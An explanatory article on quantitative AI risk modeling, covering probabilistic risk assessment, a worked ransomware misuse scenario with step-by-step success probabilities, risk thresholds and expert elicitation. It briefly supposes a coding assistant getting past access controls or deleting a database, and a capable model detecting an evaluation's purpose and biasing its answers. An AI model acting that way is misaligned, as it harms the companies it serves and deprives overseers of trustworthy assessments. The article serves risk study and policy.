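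Analysts have not agreed on a list of hazards from general-purpose AI. The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lists a large number of proposed risks, many of which overlap. The worst accidents on the list have not happened, so analysts have no record from which to estimate their frequency. Cyberattacks are common, but databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI helped the attacker.

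### Tracing paths from abilities to harm

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment addressed the missing list in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). As Jackson and colleagues describe the method, assessors work through a four-part taxonomy instead of starting from a few well-known scenarios. The taxonomy covers what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which areas of life it could affect. For each entry, assessors ask what harm could follow if the system were very good at it, or if it were bad at it. They then trace paths forward from the system's features to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would enable them.

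A coding assistant with access to a company's servers might cause harm by finding a way past access controls, which takes skill, or by deleting a database by mistake. An assessor who looked only for dangerous skills would miss the second risk.

For the likelihood of a scenario, the method multiplies three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

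Because nobody knows these numbers well, assessors place the result in a band that covers a wide range of odds. They combine this band with a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and collect the ratings in a report card.

Suppose an assessor estimates the three probabilities at 50%, 10% and 1%. The product is 1 in 2,000, which would fall in a band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the last two estimates could each be wrong by a factor of five, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 80 to 1 in 50,000. A band shows uncertainty better than a single number does, but one band can still be too narrow when several guesses are multiplied. Assessors are asked to document their uncertainty and assumptions, which should help a reader notice when the band is too narrow.

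A systematic search also produces a great many paths. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting choice of scenarios as potentially overwhelming. Its method covers fewer scenarios in more detail.

### One ransomware scenario in numbers

Murray and colleagues model a misuse scenario with four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. They first estimate these without AI, then ask experts how each would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability.

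*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, a gang of about ten people uses a flaw in a public web application to break into a company with 75 to 250 employees. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

No register of such gangs exists, so the paper estimates their number in steps. It starts with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others, and assumes that 200 of them are gangs of the right size. It then assumes that 40% of those attack companies this small, that 40% both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% get in through a software flaw:

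200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9

The paper rounds this to 10, with a range of 1 to 40. It estimates 200 attempts per gang per year, with a range of 75 to 500.

An attempt has to pass every step in the following table. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Most likely chance of success | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
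| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find the important systems | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to them | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Stay in contact with the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% |
| Get paid | 30% | 15–50% |

The first nine steps multiply to 6.4%, and all ten to 1.9%. With 10 gangs making 200 attempts each, that gives

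2,000 × 0.064 ≈ 128 companies with stolen and encrypted data
2,000 × 0.019 ≈ 38 ransoms paid

Such gangs seek ransoms of about $100,000, so the payments come to about $4 million a year. This excludes recovery costs, which the 90 companies that do not pay also bear.

These products are only a rough guide. Murray and colleagues point out that multiplying most likely values is statistically unsound, because the most likely value of a lopsided distribution can be far from its average. Their software instead fits a curve to each range, repeatedly draws values from the curves and reports the spread of results. They also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

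Readers can use the published figures to check whether the inputs agree with one another. The paper's estimate of the number of attempts, which is based on past attacks, assumes that about 10% succeed technically, but the steps in the table give 6.4%. The paper also considered that a gang might need about 12 paid ransoms a year to keep going, but the most likely values give each gang only about 4. Either the gangs can manage with fewer, or they make more attempts, or some of the steps are easier than the table suggests.

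The condition that earlier steps have succeeded matters because carelessness can be a common cause of failure, like the rain that weakened both of the car's barriers. A company that neglects its updates probably neglects its backups too. An expert who pictures an average company at every step, rather than one that has already let the attacker in, will overestimate how difficult the attack is.

### Estimating what AI adds

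Murray and colleagues used two sets of test tasks to connect these numbers to AI. Cybench has 40 exercises of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each set. They then asked experts to estimate each quantity in the scenario if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given level of difficulty.

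The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each gave 50 estimates with ranges for the ransomware scenario, discussed them with the others and then revised them. This took so much time that the team used human experts for only that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, it asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different security experts.

Access to the best AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The expected damage would rise further if a model could solve even the hardest of the chosen tasks. Models have improved a great deal since autumn 2025, so this second case probably describes the present better.

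In the other two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts did argue that current tools might get in a skilled attacker's way. But part of the drop came from the shape of their ranges. Suppose the number of gangs is most likely 10 and could be anywhere from 1 to 40. A common formula gives the average as

(1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5

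Now an estimator decides that AI raises the most likely number to 12, but gives a narrower range of 6 to 18:

(6 + 4 × 12 + 18) / 6 = 12

The average has fallen even though the estimator believes that AI attracts more gangs. The paper identifies this problem, which is a good reason not to conclude that AI makes espionage less damaging.

In the ransomware scenario, the probabilities estimated by the experts simulated with a language model were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates for numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large. If the human experts were closer to the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

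Other simplifications push the estimates in different directions. The scenarios assume that attackers can use all of an AI model's abilities despite its safeguards, and that defenders do not respond with better tools. Both assumptions raise the estimate. But the risk model treats the number of attackers as unrelated to their chance of success, which can lower it. If AI doubled that chance and higher profits then doubled the number of gangs, successful attacks would quadruple, but the estimate would only double.

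### From an estimate to a limit

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 proposal by several of the people who later reported on the workshop, starts from the decision a regulator or company has to make. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, the proposal uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat exceeds a set limit. If that probability is too high, the company might have to pause deployment or submit to an audit. The network models attack and defence as a whole system, with variables for protective measures, rather than following one attack step by step.

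For example, a rule could require the chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year to stay below 1%. It would block an AI model with a 5% chance per year of enabling a $2 billion attack, but allow one that adds the same expected damage, $100 million a year, through a steady series of small frauds. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, already uses $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths, in its definition of catastrophic risk, but leaves most details of the assessment open.

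The proposal acknowledges two familiar weaknesses of Bayesian networks that apply here: they can't represent feedback between attackers and defenders, and they need large probability tables that there is little past data to fill.

Applying a limit also requires more complete coverage than making a comparison does. Some workshop participants thought current methods may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm. If the estimates for the covered scenarios are sound, a lower bound of 3% would show that a model breaks a 1% limit, but a lower bound of 0.5% would not show that it complies, because the missing scenarios could bring the total above 1%.

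### What the experts could not settle

The workshop paper compares the December 2025 method with the January 2026 proposal. Wisakanto and people who worked on each helped write it, so it is not an outside assessment, but it openly describes how much remains unresolved.

The experts did not agree on which kind of model suits which risk. Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks make different assumptions, so results are hard to compare when teams use different kinds of model. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Representing such links can require a separate estimate for each pair of inputs, and the number of pairs rises from 10 with 5 inputs to 45 with 10. A poor estimate may do more harm than leaving the link out.

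Many participants expected the field to need several models of the same risk. Two models might give different estimates of the annual damage but both predict that better backups would prevent more of it than better passwords. Jackson and colleagues consider such agreement a useful signal, possibly more important for decisions than an accurate total. The signal is much weaker if both models take their inputs from the same few experts.

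Those experts are hard to find because few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Professional forecasters are easier to recruit but may lack the technical knowledge. Language models are cheap and always available, but using them to estimate the risk from language models is circular. A more capable model might also detect the purpose of the questions and bias its answers.

Validation is the least developed part of AI risk modeling. Researchers can compare flood models with past floods, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not occurred. Workshop participants suggested checking parts of a model instead. In an uplift study, researchers give an AI model to some novices but not others, and compare how well the two groups do on a task. If a risk model predicts that AI doubles the success rate at one step, such a study can test that prediction. Murray and colleagues hope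 to register their predictions before such studies begin.

They have already run one small check on their reviewers. They falsified three of 12 probabilities and gave all 12, with reasons, to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three false ones. This suggests that a competent reviewer notices gross errors, but one reviewer and three planted errors are weak evidence. The check also does not show that the other nine probabilities were right.

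The workshop also recommended recording the assumption behind every number, so that analysts know what to revise when a more capable model comes out or criminals change their methods. Participants mostly wanted updates after such events as well as on a regular schedule, but they doubted that the small groups doing this work could keep up.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most advanced models, the code asks signatories to model and estimate "systemic" risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. This means working out how a model could lead to harm and judging how likely and severe the harm would be, either as a number or as a verbal rating.

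The Code calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues note that it does not specify which methods qualify and that experts disagree about this. One company could therefore submit a Bayesian network and another a one-page risk matrix, and a regulator would have no common scale for comparing them.

Better test results alone would not solve this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, warns that a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict the risk it poses in use. With every method described here, someone has to judge how the test results relate to that risk.

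### Is a bad number better than none?

Critics of quantified AI risk worry about false precision. Jackson and colleagues partly share that concern, writing that a more detailed model can give "a false sense of accuracy" when data are poor. In the ransomware scenario, for example, changing only the number of gangs from 1 to 40 raises the number of ransoms paid from about 4 to about 150. Ten carefully researched probabilities do not narrow that range. A minister who hears "38 ransoms a year" without the range will believe that analysts know far more than they do, and the *Reactor Safety Study* shows how easily a summary can omit the range.

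The usual reply, which risk analysts also make to safety engineers, is that people who avoid numbers still rely on estimates. A company that releases a model because it gives attackers no "significant" help has judged how many attackers there are and what stops them. But it has not written that judgement down, so nobody can tell whether "significant" meant 10% more attacks or ten times as many. Murray and colleagues add that if a prediction of ten times the damage turns out to be wrong, analysts can learn from the error. The mismatch between 4 and 12 ransoms per gang was discovered only because the paper had published its inputs.

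This reply makes a persuasive case for writing estimates down with their ranges and reasons, but it does not show that the estimates are good enough for every use. Some conclusions need very little accuracy. In the ransomware scenario, halving the chance that malicious code runs would halve the number of successful attacks, whether there are 1 or 40 gangs, as long as the gangs do not find a way around the new defence. A defender can therefore use the risk model to compare such measures even if its total is wrong by a factor of ten. But a company that wants to release an AI model because its estimated risk is just under a limit needs an accurate total, and no one has yet shown that any of these methods can provide one.
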